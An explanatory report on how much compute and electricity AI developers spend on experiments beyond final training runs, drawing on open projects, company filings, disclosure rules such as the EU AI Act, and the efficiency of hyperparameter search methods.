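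Development energy was also somewhat concentrated in BLOOM, where one trial model used more than a third of it. The early OLMo figures give only totals for each model size, so they don't show whether a few runs dominated. Compute depends on how long a model trains as well as on its size, and the 20 OLMo development runs on models with fewer than 1 billion weights averaged 1,450 GPU-hours, twice the average for models with 7 billion.

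### Why the multipliers differ

| | BLOOM | Early OLMo | Olmo 3 | Moshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | BigScience runs on one supercomputer | 813 development runs and full training of the series | All stages from pretraining to reinforcement learning | 3,534 logged runs and totals for Helium |
| Basis for power use | Rated power of GPUs | Measured GPU power, plus cooling | Measured GPU power, scaled up for other equipment and cooling | Assumed 95% GPU utilization, plus other equipment and cooling |
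| GPU-hours | 3.46 million | 1.65 million | 8.34 million | 3.26 million |
| Electricity | 1.2 GWh | 1.4 GWh | 12.3 GWh | 5 GWh |
| Emissions | 66 tonnes | 493 tonnes | 4,251 tonnes | 319 tonnes |
| Final share of GPU-hours | 31% | 59% | 18% | under 4% |
| Multiplier in GPU-hours | 3.2 | 1.7 | 5.6 | about 27 |
| Multiplier in electricity | 2.7 | 1.5 | 5.2 | about 27 |

The emissions figures for all projects except BLOOM include hardware manufacturing. Olmo 3's electricity and emissions figures include synthetic data generation, but its GPU-hours and multipliers do not. Moshi's two multipliers are the same because the estimate assumes constant power for all runs.

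Novelty seems to explain much of Moshi's high multiplier. The best evidence comes from within the project, where one laboratory built both Helium, a standard text model, and a new kind of speech model. Helium's final run took 15.5% of its total compute, a multiplier of about 6.5, while the multiplier for the main speech model was around 40. The final runs were not very different in size, at roughly 70,000 GPU-hours for Helium and 45,000 for pretraining the main speech model. But the laboratory used nearly 2 million GPU-hours in total on the main speech model, compared with about 460,000 on Helium.

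Kyutai spent 25% of the project's compute on early exploration because it had little published work on speech models to draw on. However, López-Rauhut and colleagues had no run logs for Helium, so they could not check whether its compute total covers early experiments as fully as the main model's logs do.

The team developed the data generator, a variant of the main model, once the main design was in place. Its final run took 10.6% of the compute for post-training (here the stage that teaches the model to take turns in conversation), compared with only 0.9% for the main model. The data generator needed much less experimentation in proportion to its final run because the team had already answered many of the questions while developing the main model.

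The multiplier also depends on where a project is considered to start. If Kyutai had published the data generator separately, Moshi's multiplier would have been around 10, and the exploration behind the generator would have counted toward a different project. Kyutai was a new laboratory and built Moshi from scratch, so little of the work fell outside the count. Olmo 3, by contrast, drew on experience from earlier OLMo models. If the 1.65 million GPU-hours for those models counted as development for Olmo 3, its multiplier would rise from 5.6 to 6.7.

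Differences in what the teams logged change the multipliers by less than the gap between Moshi and the others. Moshi's total includes ablations the team ran mostly after training the final model, while Morrison and colleagues count only experiments before the final runs as development for Olmo 3. Removing ablations, safety analyses, failed runs and debugging from Moshi's total would still leave a multiplier of about 20. Counting the synthetic data for Olmo 3 as development would raise its electricity multiplier from 5.2 to 6.3. The effect on BLOOM's multiplier is unknown because nobody has published a total for the experiments that members ran on other machines.

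The multiplier also depends on how many models share the same experiments. The early OLMo total includes full training runs for about a dozen models, several of them similar in size and design. Lessons from one could help with the next, and each additional model added to the final compute. A team that ran the same experiments but released only one model would have a higher multiplier, even though it used less energy.

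### Applying the figures to other models

These projects are too few and too different to give a typical multiplier. Two come from the same institute, and all produced text or speech models, so they are weak evidence about image or video generation. Teams that publish their development compute may also work differently from those that don't. The figures don't show how the multiplier changes as final runs grow, because the projects also differed in novelty, number of stages and method of counting.

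Morrison and colleagues suggest that a development share like Olmo 3's is typical of language model development, citing estimates from company finances in a similar range. SmolLM3, from the same period, is a counterexample if its published figure covers most of the experiments, since a multiplier close to 1.5 means a development share of only about a third. López-Rauhut and colleagues are more cautious and write that their numbers for Moshi do not apply directly to other projects.

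Estimates of a project's total compute are very uncertain even for an ordinary text model. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports 574,564 GPU-hours and 21.1 tonnes of emissions for pretraining Lucie, which, like BLOOM, was trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The multipliers for text models in the projects above range from 1.5 for the early OLMo series to about 6.5 for Helium. Applied to Lucie, they would put the whole project between 0.9 and 3.7 million GPU-hours.

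## What company accounts show about experiments

Commercial developers rarely publish run logs like those behind Olmo 3 or Moshi. But a company must publish accounts to list its shares on a stock exchange, and an AI developer's accounts can include its spending on computing for research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed this spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, filed its accounts in October. The figures are in dollars, so estimating the share that went to experiments requires several assumptions, and estimating the electricity used requires several more.

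### Estimating the share of final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, divided the estimated cost of training a company's released models by everything the company had spent on research compute. The total for research came from the two companies' listing documents. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations that each model's training had needed and converted it to dollars:

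cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that companies used Nvidia H800 chips, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, at a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They also assumed that pretraining runs achieved 15% to 35% of that peak speed, a fraction called utilization. At 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost $2.2 million. Across the full ranges of utilization and price, the cost would be between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

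Companies pay for research some months before they release the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared the spending in each period with the models released about a quarter later. They also included an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, made with the same procedure.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
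| Research compute | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | about $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Research compute divided by final runs | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The last row resembles a development multiplier but covers more, because research compute at these companies includes synthetic data generation, basic research and models they never released. Olmo 3's electricity multiplier of 6.3, which includes synthetic data, is within the three companies' range.

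### How reliable the three shares are

Denain and Wu acknowledge that the error bars on all three shares are wide. They ran 50,000 simulations, varying utilization, price and any unknown training compute. Within each simulation, they used the same utilization and price for every model because they expected both to depend mostly on market conditions. Errors in utilization and price therefore don't average out across a company's models.

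The share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models gives a share of 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the rest of the company, because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Adding Hailuo 02 back at the low or high end of its cost range would give about 16% or 48%, so final runs would take less than half the money even in the most expensive case.

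The spending totals may also be too low. Epoch AI's data on company finances put MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu give for those quarters and the one before. Both figures can't be right, and if the three-quarter figure is correct, the share for final runs was lower than 22.6%. Z.ai's total leaves out the cost of hardware the company owns, and including it would lower that company's share for final runs too.

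Reinforcement learning could have the opposite effect. Denain and Wu put its hardware utilization at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving the assumed utilization doubles the estimated cost of a run, so the choice of range could matter for models that undergo a lot of reinforcement learning.

None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the main result, that most research spending went to something other than final runs. OpenAI's final runs would account for half of its research compute spending only if they had cost five times the estimate.

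The differences between the companies are harder to interpret. A company behind the leaders can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders' publications or training on their models' output. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and that Anthropic had accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and its share was close to OpenAI's. When a company does skip experiments this way, part of the energy used to develop its model appears in another company's accounts.

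### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, shows much larger spending, with $8.945 billion going to compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, as Rowan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. Most of the money went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

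Research compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, and about $6 billion or more if everything except serving customers counts as research. These figures do not separate experiments from final runs, and they may include other work, such as generating data or running AI agents that do research. If final runs made up the same share as at the other three companies, they cost between $0.4 billion and $1 billion of the $4.5 billion, and the remaining $3.5 billion to $4.1 billion went to experiments and other research.

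### Why spending is a poor measure of energy

Anthropic's infrastructure contracts can require it to pay for capacity it does not use, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). Idle chips still use electricity, but less than chips in use.

Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Denain and Wu warn that a dollar spent on experiments may therefore buy fewer operations than one spent on a final run. The difference in electricity per dollar should be smaller, since a GPU that computes slowly can still draw a lot of power. In the Olmo 3 project, development accounted for 82% of GPU-hours and only a slightly smaller share of GPU electricity, so shares of rented time and energy can be close. However, the Olmo 3 figures don't include machines sitting idle between runs.

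Compute prices also vary within one company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic attributed much of its third-quarter loss to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute that quarter, according to the investment research company Sacra, about half of it on short-term compute. If the short-term price was 50% higher, for example, the $5.0 billion bought as many hours as $3.3 billion would have under the longer contracts. Applying the long-term price to all the spending would then overstate the quarter's electricity use by about a fifth.

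### From dollars to terawatt-hours

With these cautions, Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 gives a rough upper figure for electricity:

$4.5 billion ÷ $2 per GPU-hour × 1.4 kW = 3.15 billion kWh, or about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Research took half of the compute and infrastructure bill, the least that "most" can mean.
- All of this money paid for chips at $2 per GPU-hour, within the range that Denain and Wu used for 2024 and 2025.
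- Each chip and its share of the other equipment and cooling drew 1.4 kW, between the 1.25 kW estimated for Olmo 3 and the 1.6 kW for Moshi.
- The chips were busy the whole time.

Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which have different prices and power needs, so the GPU here stands for an average rented chip.

The estimate would be 4.2 TWh at $1.50 per GPU-hour and 2.1 TWh at $3. The main estimate would fall to 2.2 TWh if average power were 70% of the assumed level because chips were idle or lightly used, and would rise to 4.2 TWh if $6 billion were counted as research instead of $4.5 billion. The true figure could lie outside this range, but it is probably a few terawatt-hours, rather than a few tenths of one or a few tens.

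OpenAI's figures provide a check on the conversion, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives this capacity as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it grew steadily during 2025, it averaged 1.25 GW, which would use 11 TWh over the year at full power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, so each billion dollars corresponded to at most 0.7 TWh, the same as in the Anthropic estimate.

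The check works less well for 2024. With an average capacity of about 0.4 GW, OpenAI could have used at most 3.5 TWh. At 0.7 TWh per billion dollars, the $5 billion for research would account for all of that, leaving nothing for ChatGPT's users. The conversion rate must be too high for that year, perhaps because OpenAI paid more than $2 per GPU-hour.

Even so, these amounts are much larger than those for the open projects. Half a year of Anthropic's research would have used about 250 times as much electricity as the whole Olmo 3 project.

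### Research compared with serving users

People often assume that inference, the use of finished models to answer requests, must take far more energy than research, because a popular model answers so many requests. The developers' accounts show the opposite for their own spending. Epoch AI compiled these figures:

| | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
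| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Those for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain. Epoch AI counted Anthropic's reported model training costs as research compute. It estimated inference costs from the company's revenue of $4.5 billion and reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the entire cost of sales was computing.

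All three rows leave out inference on other companies' machines. Cloud providers such as Amazon run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's compute. Research would then have been about 48% of the total in 2025 instead of 60%. The gap may be larger for MiniMax and Z.ai, which have published most of their models, if many people run those models on other hardware. If we counted everyone's use of a model instead of only its developer's spending, inference could easily be the largest share.

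Research has so far remained a major use of Anthropic's compute despite rapid growth in sales. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took about 40% of the company's compute spending in 2025. That share was less than a third in the first half of 2026, even though revenue was 14 times as high as in the first half of 2025. The two shares come from different kinds of accounts, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

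### Research compared with all data centers

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or about 242 TWh per half-year. Anthropic's 3 TWh over six months is 1.3% of the half-year figure. The true share may be closer to 1%, because data centers probably used more electricity in 2026 and the 3 TWh is an upper figure under its assumptions. If Anthropic divides its research compute as the other three companies did, final runs would account for 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of the 1.3%.

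This covers only one company's research, and it is small next to the electricity that data centers use for everything else. Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo that Epoch AI cites, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW. Running all 3.3 GW at full power for a year would take 29 TWh. If 60% of that went to research, as in the 2025 figures for Anthropic's spending, the two companies' research would use about 17 TWh, or 3.6% of what all data centers used in 2025. Together they had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and other developers also run experiments.

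The amounts are also growing fast. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Electricity use will grow more slowly than spending if chips become more efficient, but research will still take a rising share of data center electricity unless total data center use grows as quickly.

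Research energy is therefore probably large enough to matter for the largest developers. By the estimate above, Anthropic's research, excluding final runs, used at most 2.4 to 2.8 TWh in six months. Even a tenth of that, about 0.25 TWh, would be as much electricity as 20 projects the size of Olmo 3 used.

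## What developers disclose about development energy

Investors can read how much MiniMax or Anthropic spends on research computing, but the main sources on how much electricity the experiments used are the reports that developers publish with their models. Most of these reports cover only the final runs.

### What a typical report contains

Morrison and colleagues reviewed the environmental figures in the reports on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's own earlier models. The table summarizes their findings and adds two other recent assessments.

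| Model | Published figures | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Electricity and emissions, assuming full GPU power throughout | Final runs |
| Gemma (2024) | One emissions total for all the models | Pretraining |
| Olmo 2 (2025) | Electricity, emissions and water | Final runs |
| Mistral Large 2 (2025) | Emissions, water and depletion of minerals | Training and use, with no mention of experiments |
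| Lucie 7B (2026) | GPU-hours and emissions | Pretraining |

Even the figures for final runs are often rough. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, found widespread reliance on indirect estimates of training energy in its review *Measuring What Matters*. Assuming that hardware draws full power overstates the energy of a final run, by about 8% for the larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining. Leaving out experiments causes a much larger error in the other direction, and would have understated the electricity used for Olmo 3 by a factor of five.

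Some developers acknowledge that they have not reported development energy. DeepMind's report on its Gopher model detailed the compute used for evaluation but left out "compute arising from development", as López-Rauhut and colleagues point out. Meta published a logbook of informal staff comments from the development of OPT but did not quantify the incidents in it. Facebook and Google have also published company-wide figures. Facebook gave the share of its AI power capacity that went to experiments, while Google combined research, testing and production in one total.

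The same gap in disclosure exists outside language models. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of twelve leading AI models for weather and climate. The developers of three gave no compute figure, and those of the other nine reported compute only for the final run.

### Mistral's life cycle assessment

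The French developer Mistral disclosed more than most companies when it published a life cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that the model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water. These figures include server manufacturing and the electricity for cooling, and two outside consultancies reviewed the study.

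Mistral's published totals for Large 2 combine training with 18 months of use up to January 2025, but the company released the model only in July 2024. Mistral doesn't explain the discrepancy in its summary. It may have counted the use of earlier models, or work before the release.

The summary also does not mention experiments or failed runs. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the study, describes the scope as complete, from hardware manufacturing to training and inference. Mistral followed AFNOR Spec 2314, a French method for "frugal AI" that covers training and inference, according to an overview from France's Direction générale des Entreprises. "Training" could include every run that led to the model or only the last one.

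The difference could be larger than the published total. If half of the 20,400 tonnes came from training and that half covered only final runs, a development multiplier of 5 would mean that the experiments added another 40,800 tonnes.

### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with each paper. Under item 8, on computing resources, authors should give the compute for each experiment and estimate the total. They should also disclose "whether the full research project required more compute than the experiments reported", for example because of preliminary or failed runs.

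An answer can meet this last request without revealing how much extra compute a project used, because the item covers only whether there was any. Průšek, Novozámský and Šroubek (2026), in *Match the Geometry Before the Surrogate*, a study of methods for finding promising molecules with few tests, reported about 6,300 process-hours on two servers. They also said that preliminary and failed runs had used more compute, which they did not report. That is a candid answer, but the missing runs could have taken 60 hours or 60,000.

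In its earlier *Reproducibility Checklist*, the 2021 language technology conference NAACL was more specific about searches. It asked for the average runtime or estimated energy use of each model and the exact number of training and evaluation runs in a hyperparameter search. Multiplying the number of runs by the average runtime gives a rough total runtime for a search, but only for experiments that authors chose to report. The NeurIPS item is meant to capture the others. Also reporting the GPU-hours for the whole project would cover both.

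### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer who doesn't know this figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The wording does not make clear whether the figure includes experiments run to develop the model, or even use after release.

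The European Commission (2025) published the transparency chapter of a voluntary code of practice in July of that year. Signatories commit to keeping this documentation up to date. They can use the code's *Model Documentation Form*, which has a field for the energy used for training, in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures. If the Commission has not set a method of measurement, they describe their own in about 100 words. If a cloud or hardware provider withholds essential information, they can enter "N/A" and state what is missing. The form has a field for the computation used to run the model after release, but none for the energy.

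The Commission has not defined "training" for the energy field, but it has for compute. The Act sets stricter duties for models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and in its guidelines on these models the European Commission (2025) explained what developers must count toward it. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Developers need not count compute used for evaluations or compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory work.

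Most ablations, trial models and failed runs fit that last description. Automated searches are harder to classify, because a program can choose the settings without any human learning from the runs. For models below the threshold, the definition is even narrower and covers only compute that directly updates the model's weights.

These definitions apply to compute thresholds, so they don't formally determine what belongs in the energy field. But the compute and energy fields are next to each other on the form and both refer to "training", so developers will probably use the same boundary for both. Under the broader definition, the Allen Institute would report about 4.0 of the Olmo 3 project's 12.3 GWh if its synthetic data were private, and 1.9 GWh if the data were public. It could leave out the 8.3 GWh for development in either case.

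The public does not see the energy figure. Developers give it to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities only on request, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose. The authorities must then protect trade secrets. Under the form, companies that build products on the model have no right to the figure. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses a "systemic risk", so the groups that publish the most about their experiments may have no legal duty to record energy use.

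The duty took effect in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and banned apps that create fake nude images. Neither change concerns energy documentation. The wording of Annex XI quoted above predates the amendment.

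Future rules on measurement could still cover the energy used in experiments. The Commission consulted developers from April to May 15, 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), for a study that may lead to an energy label for AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the consultation covered energy use in development as well as in training and operation. The Commission has also requested technical standards, including one on developing general-purpose models efficiently. Germany's network regulator notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards are not yet available, so the detailed documentation requirements are still undefined.

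### Proposals for fuller reporting

Morrison and colleagues want developers to report the energy use of every stage, including post-training and data generation, and to at least apply a multiplier to account for development. They also ask developers to disclose the data center's efficiency, cooling method and power sources, and chip manufacturers to disclose the impact of production. López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that developers should routinely publish the energy use of complete research projects, broken down by stage.

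A multiplier is easy to publish, but it doesn't show other developers where savings would matter, as the breakdown by stage for Olmo 3 does. It is also easy to misread, as the confusion over OPT and the early OLMo models showed. Publishing two totals, one for the final runs and one for everything, would prevent such misreadings and take no more effort.

Other proposals would help only if they defined training more clearly. Mistral AI suggests that companies could be required to report the impact of training a model and of each use. The French telecoms regulator Arcep (2025) proposes a transparency requirement for the largest providers, with a common method that could draw on the French framework for frugal AI. That framework covers training and inference, so companies could comply and still leave out their experiments.

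### Objections to reporting development energy

Patterson and colleagues argued in 2021 that no one would be able to verify a paper's claims about preliminary work. Outsiders can't repeat months of experiments on abandoned ideas, though they can in principle repeat a final run and measure its energy. The researchers therefore prioritized publishing final runs in enough detail for others to check. They drew on experience with computer benchmarks, where requiring people to publish everything needed to repeat a test had deterred them from fudging results. They also suggested that practitioners might develop rules of thumb for estimating total energy from the final run.

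Readers who have only a paper can't easily verify the development energy it reports. Few outsiders could afford to repeat even the final run of a large model, but there are other ways to check. Kyutai gave its logs to independent researchers, Mistral had consultants review its study, and the European Commission can demand information from developers. Verifying compute is difficult even for regulators, and the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes an analysis of how they might check both declared and undeclared training runs.

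Even unverified figures are useful. Developers have more reason to understate their energy use than to exaggerate it, so a published total is probably a minimum. Developing a rule of thumb also requires such figures, but the multipliers in the open projects, which range from 1.5 to 27, vary too much to provide one yet.

A project may also have no clear beginning, especially at laboratories that build on their own earlier work, as López-Rauhut and colleagues note. Developers can deal with this by stating the dates and types of run they counted. Companies can also report all their research computing for a year, so they don't have to divide it among models.

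Companies may also worry about revealing trade secrets. A breakdown by stage could show competitors where a laboratory is concentrating its research, and the compute used for a single unreleased model could be sensitive. An annual total reveals much less, and MiniMax and Z.ai have already given investors similar figures in dollars. If even a total is too sensitive, developers could report it confidentially to the AI Office, which already has to protect the other information on the form.

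The last common objection is that disclosure takes too much work. When EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, critics said that measuring environmental impact would be too complicated, especially for smaller companies, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Magazine #3* (2023). AlgorithmWatch replied that easy-to-use tools already existed. Morrison and colleagues cite their work on Olmo 3 as proof that detailed accounting is feasible, since they recorded GPU power at sub-second intervals and separated the results by stage.

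A basic total takes much less effort. Dainelli and colleagues point out that shared computing clusters already record GPU-hours for each job, so researchers can add them up without extra software. Sorting the runs by purpose is harder, especially after the fact, so the group advises teams to start tracking with the first experiment.

### Whether disclosure changes behavior

Patterson and colleagues hoped that publishing energy figures would lead researchers to compete on efficiency as well as accuracy. They reported that some of their colleagues at Google, after reading early drafts of the 2021 paper, switched to a data center with a smaller carbon footprint to train a large language model. This anecdote involves a few people at one company who changed where they trained a model, so it is not evidence that disclosure leads anyone to run fewer experiments.

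Disclosing energy use only for final runs could encourage more experiments, because a team can lower its published figure by searching longer for an efficient design without reporting the energy used in the search. For example, a report on only the Evolved Transformer's final run would show how much energy it saved over the original Transformer, but not how much Google used to find the design.

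## How search methods set the number of runs

A hyperparameter search tries configurations, each a complete set of hyperparameter values. The energy it uses depends on how many configurations it tries and how long each one trains. Some search methods save energy by choosing configurations well, so they need to try fewer, and others by stopping weak runs early. Published savings range from 8% to more than 90%, but the highest figures come from comparisons with searches that train every configuration to the end.

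### Grid search

In a grid search, researchers pick a few values for each hyperparameter and train the model once with every combination. With k values for each of d hyperparameters, this takes kᵈ runs. At five values each, two hyperparameters need 25 runs and six need 15,625. If each run took one GPU-hour and drew as much power as in the Olmo 3 project, the larger grid would use about 20 MWh. Trying ten values of each hyperparameter instead of five would use 64 times as much energy.

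This growth forces teams to keep their grids small. In the 2019 case study, the 123 grid searches used to develop the NLP pipeline averaged only 39 jobs each.

A grid also wastes most of its runs when only a few hyperparameters matter. If a team tries three learning rates with three values of a second setting that turns out to have no effect, it does nine runs but tests only three learning rates. In the grid of 15,625 runs, if only the learning rate mattered, the team would test each of five learning rates 3,125 times.

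### Random search

In a random search, researchers set a range for each hyperparameter and draw every configuration at random from those ranges. The chance that n draws include at least one of the best 5% of configurations is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

In random search, the chance that at least one of n independent runs uses settings from the best 5% of the search space is 1 − 0.95^n, which passes 95% at 59 runs. Finding settings in the best 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs. These counts don't depend on the number of hyperparameters, so 59 runs are enough for six hyperparameters or sixty. However, the best 5% may still be poor if the researchers chose bad ranges.

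Random search beats a grid when only a few settings matter, because every run tests a new value of each setting. Nine random runs try nine learning rates, instead of the three in a three-by-three grid. Varying the irrelevant settings at the same time does no harm.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared random search with grid search on eight small image-classification tasks. Other researchers had tuned neural networks for these tasks with grids that averaged 100 runs. Random searches of eight runs, over seven hyperparameters, matched or beat the grids' accuracy. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways of preprocessing the data to the search, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 runs to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more runs, it found better models than it had without the preprocessing options.

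They then estimated how much each hyperparameter affected accuracy. Only one to four of the seven mattered on any one task. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied from task to task, so no single small grid would have suited every task. Even a grid with four values for each of four important hyperparameters would need 256 runs.

Random runs are also independent of each other, so a team can stop whenever the results are good enough, add more runs later, or ignore those that crash. In a grid search, missing runs leave gaps that a careful team would have to fill.

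Random search works less well when good configurations are rare. In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) found it unreliable for deep belief networks, an older type of model with many more settings. Methods that learned from earlier runs gave better results.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is the best-known method of this kind. It starts with a few random runs and fits a statistical model to their results. The model predicts the accuracy of any untried configuration, with a margin of uncertainty. A formula called the acquisition function uses both numbers to choose the next configuration. The program runs that configuration, updates the statistical model with the result, and repeats the process.

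Suppose the best accuracy so far is 80%. The statistical model predicts 81% for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 79% for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A has an 84% chance of beating 80% and B has a 42% chance, so an acquisition function that maximizes the probability of improvement would choose A. But B could beat 80% by a wider margin. Its expected improvement is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for A, so a function that maximizes expected improvement would choose B.

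When a statistical model guides the search, the user decides when to stop, so no formula gives the number of runs. Fitting that model takes little energy compared with training a large network. The main practical drawback is that running many configurations at once is harder, because each choice depends on earlier results.

In *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training*, Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023) compared Bayesian optimization with random and grid search. They tuned three or five hyperparameters for three small networks on two image datasets. Each search had 64 rounds, and in each round they trained the network eight times with the same configuration. The 18,432 training runs averaged about 17 seconds each on one GPU.

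| | Average rounds until accuracy leveled off | Highest accuracy, out of 12 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimization | 27 | 9 |
| Grid search | 36 | 2 |
| Random search | 39 | 1 |

Yarally and colleagues conclude that Bayesian optimization is the most energy-efficient of the three, although they compared the number of rounds and did not measure the energy of the searches. Rounds are a fair substitute here because, in a separate experiment on one of the networks, the choice of hyperparameters changed the energy of a run by only about 1%. Bayesian optimization would therefore have used about 30% less energy than random search to reach its best result, which was usually better than random search's.

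A team gets this saving only if it stops after about 27 rounds, and it can't know in advance when accuracy will level off. The grid search in the comparison was also much more like a random search than an ordinary grid search. A full grid with five values for each of five hyperparameters has 3,125 points, so the researchers sampled 64 of them at random.

Other tests have been less favorable to Bayesian optimization. In *Hyperband*, Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) tried three well-known versions on image networks with eight hyperparameters. None consistently beat a random search with twice as many runs, so they did not reliably halve the number of runs needed.

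### Stopping weak runs early

All these methods train every configuration to the end, even when it is clearly doing badly. Successive halving instead gives every configuration a short trial, keeps the best ones, trains those for longer and repeats. Despite the name, it often keeps only a third or a quarter each time.

Suppose a team has 81 configurations and a full run takes 81 units of training, where a unit might be one pass through the data. With a factor of 3, each round keeps the best third and trains them three times as long:

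| Round | Configurations | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| All rounds | | | 405 |

Training all 81 configurations fully would take 6,561 units, so successive halving saves 94% if every round restarts training from the beginning. If the team stores its models and resumes training them each round, the search takes 297 units and saves 95%.

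Whether successive halving saves energy depends on the baseline. The 405 units equal five full runs, and a team that had enough compute for only five would never have trained all 81 configurations. Successive halving saves this team no energy, but it lets the team search about 16 times as many configurations.

### Configurations that start slowly

Successive halving works only if early results are a good guide to final ones. A low learning rate, for example, can make a model improve slowly at first but end up better. Consider two kinds of configuration, with a validation loss (the error on data held back from training) that depends on the number of units t:

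- Fast starters, 95% of the total: loss = 0.30 + 0.40 / t
- Slow starters, 5% of the total: loss = 0.20 + 1.20 / t

After one unit, the fast starters have a loss of 0.70 and the slow starters 1.40. The slow starters catch up at eight units and finish at about 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the fast starters. But the search above would have dropped all the slow starters after the first round, when it keeps only the best 27.

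The team could protect them by training all 81 configurations for nine units before the first cut. The search would then take three rounds of 729 units, or 2,187 in total. This is more than five times the original total, and it reduces the saving over full training from 94% to 67%.

Nobody knows beforehand how long a configuration must train to be judged fairly. Lisha Li and colleagues designed Hyperband to deal with this by running successive halving several times, with the first cut at a different point each time. In their version of the 81-unit example, Hyperband runs five searches, which start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 configurations and make the first cut after 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units. The last is a random search with five full runs. Together, the five searches take 1,701 units, 4.2 times as many as the search that cuts earliest.

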